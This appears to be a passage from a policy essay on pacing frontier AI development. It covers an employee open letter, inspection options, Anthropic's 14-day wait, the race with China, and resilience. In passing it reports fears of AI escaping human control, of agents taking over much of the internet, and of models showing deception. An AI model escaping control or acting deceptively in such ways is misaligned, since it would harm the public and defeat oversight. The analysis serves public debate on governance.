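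Signatories included Amodei and many of the most senior researchers, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The programmer Simon Willison reports that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August. An early count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

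The signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that people at these companies want a way to slow AI development, but it gives little reason to think they would agree on when to use it.

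Critics objected to the appeal on several grounds. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky dismisses it: "It is their company. They could just stop." The race models described earlier offer a partial answer, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that risk does not excuse companies from taking smaller steps that would barely affect their position.

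Other critics suspect the companies of trying to keep competitors out. In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down. Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for somebody other than the companies to decide the pace, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

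Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter was too mild. He compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others more than 90%. He argues that officials would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would introduce the problem by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replies that blunter wording would have lost many signatures.

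### What an inspector would have to see

A week after the letter, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to pace AI, ranging from the simplest to the one they would prefer if a government could carry it out well. Gan tests versions of these proposals in the model described earlier.

| Option | What companies must do | What an inspector has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones | That computing power goes only to serving customers |
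| Fixed shares of computing power | Use, say, at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | How the computing power is divided, whether the research is published, and how capable internal models are |
| Older models for AI research | Use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Which models staff use, and whether the work counts as AI research |
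| Ceiling on risk | Stay below a set risk of catastrophe | Models, safeguards, plans and management, followed by a judgment of the total risk |

Computing power is comparatively easy to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it can be counted and that few companies have much of it. Its list of what inspectors could verify now or soon includes the amount of computing power and how it is allocated.

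Telling safety research from work that makes models stronger is much harder, because the same experiment can serve both purposes. Under the second option, inspectors would mostly avoid the question by checking whether a company had published the results and code. A company that used the safety share to make its models stronger would pay for the work and give its competitors the benefit. But researchers may avoid working on a company's best methods if they have to publish them. The team would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some secrecy, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

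Fixed shares also slow AI too early. Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, but the team thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. A risk ceiling would shift the delay to that later period and reward companies for choosing safer designs. But it relies on judgment, and a hostile official could use it to punish one company. A rule about shares of computing power applies equally to every company, so abuse is easier to spot. That is a considerable advantage after the government's secretive handling of model releases in June 2026.

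All four options require inspectors inside the companies, and at least one company has begun admitting them voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Inspectors with this access could check most of what the table lists, but so far a company that disliked their findings could withdraw the access.

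Anthropic has also tried a weak form of the third option. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

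METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how much each wait would matter:

| Wait before using a model for AI research | Task length of the newest model compared with the newest permitted one |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Nine months | 5.7 times |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days with each new model extremely small. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level. Six waits would then add at most twelve weeks, and probably less because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment. The company may learn from it how to enforce such a rule, but the wait will not slow AI much, because a model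 that is 14 days old is hardly worse than a new one.

### When to use the brakes, and what could go wrong

Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should start once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good already, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all favour moderate trials now, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for published safety research. One reason is that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

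Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant problems, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument supports delaying a slowdown until 2026 more than it supports delaying preparation until then.

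The most common objection is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore last at most about a year. It might even protect the lead if companies used the time to improve security, since a rival could quickly steal a model that they had raced to build. A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement with China. In September 2026, according to Amodei, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards such an agreement.

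Limiting AI could also create new dangers. If companies keep buying chips during a long slowdown but cannot use them to advance their models, they could start using all that computing power at once if the agreement breaks down. AI might then advance faster than it would have without the slowdown. A government that can halt any company's AI work also gains a great deal of power over the economy. These dangers grow with the length and severity of the limit, so they are a stronger reason to avoid a pause of many years than to avoid inspections or a short trial.

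### Preparing to absorb the harm

Arvind Narayanan, one of the twenty researchers behind the *Science* proposals, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor would instead have governments put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harms and recover from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that there is time to adapt because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools, so AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They also want governments to avoid trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

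They argue in part that a model often lacks the information to detect misuse. A request for a marketing email may look identical to a request for a fraudulent one, so an email provider's filters are a better place to stop the fraud. They also warn that restrictions concentrate AI in fewer companies. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them.

Building resilience requires less proof than imposing a limit, because much of it is useful even if the warning about AI is false. Better software security also stops human criminals, and early detection of outbreaks also helps against natural diseases. Resilience can also raise the chance of danger needed to justify a limit. If a missed warning would cause nine times the loss of a false alarm, the decision rule used earlier justifies a limit at a 10% chance of danger. If better defences cut that loss to three times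 that of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 25%, and fewer models need to be restricted.

Preparation still costs money, and voters seldom reward politicians for it. It also cannot make every harm survivable. Lifland and colleagues point out that learning from failure does not work when a single failure is irreversible. If AI could cause human extinction, better hospitals and backup systems would hardly reduce the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scenarios much less likely than Lifland's team does, and the two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will spread.

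The defences are also weakest against the worst of the feared harms. The company framework that Amodei supports lists specific preparations for biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic genes and stockpiling protective equipment, and for cyberattacks, such as replacing old software in critical infrastructure. It describes the plans for AI that escapes human control as less developed and in need of much more work.

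The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. This is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for. However, Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. If that happened, defenders would have far less time to repair their systems than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

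Where defences are possible but unfinished, a short limit can give people time to complete them. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview did roughly this by letting selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before a wider group could use it to exploit them. If nobody knows how to build a defence, resilience cannot replace keeping the dangerous ability out of use.
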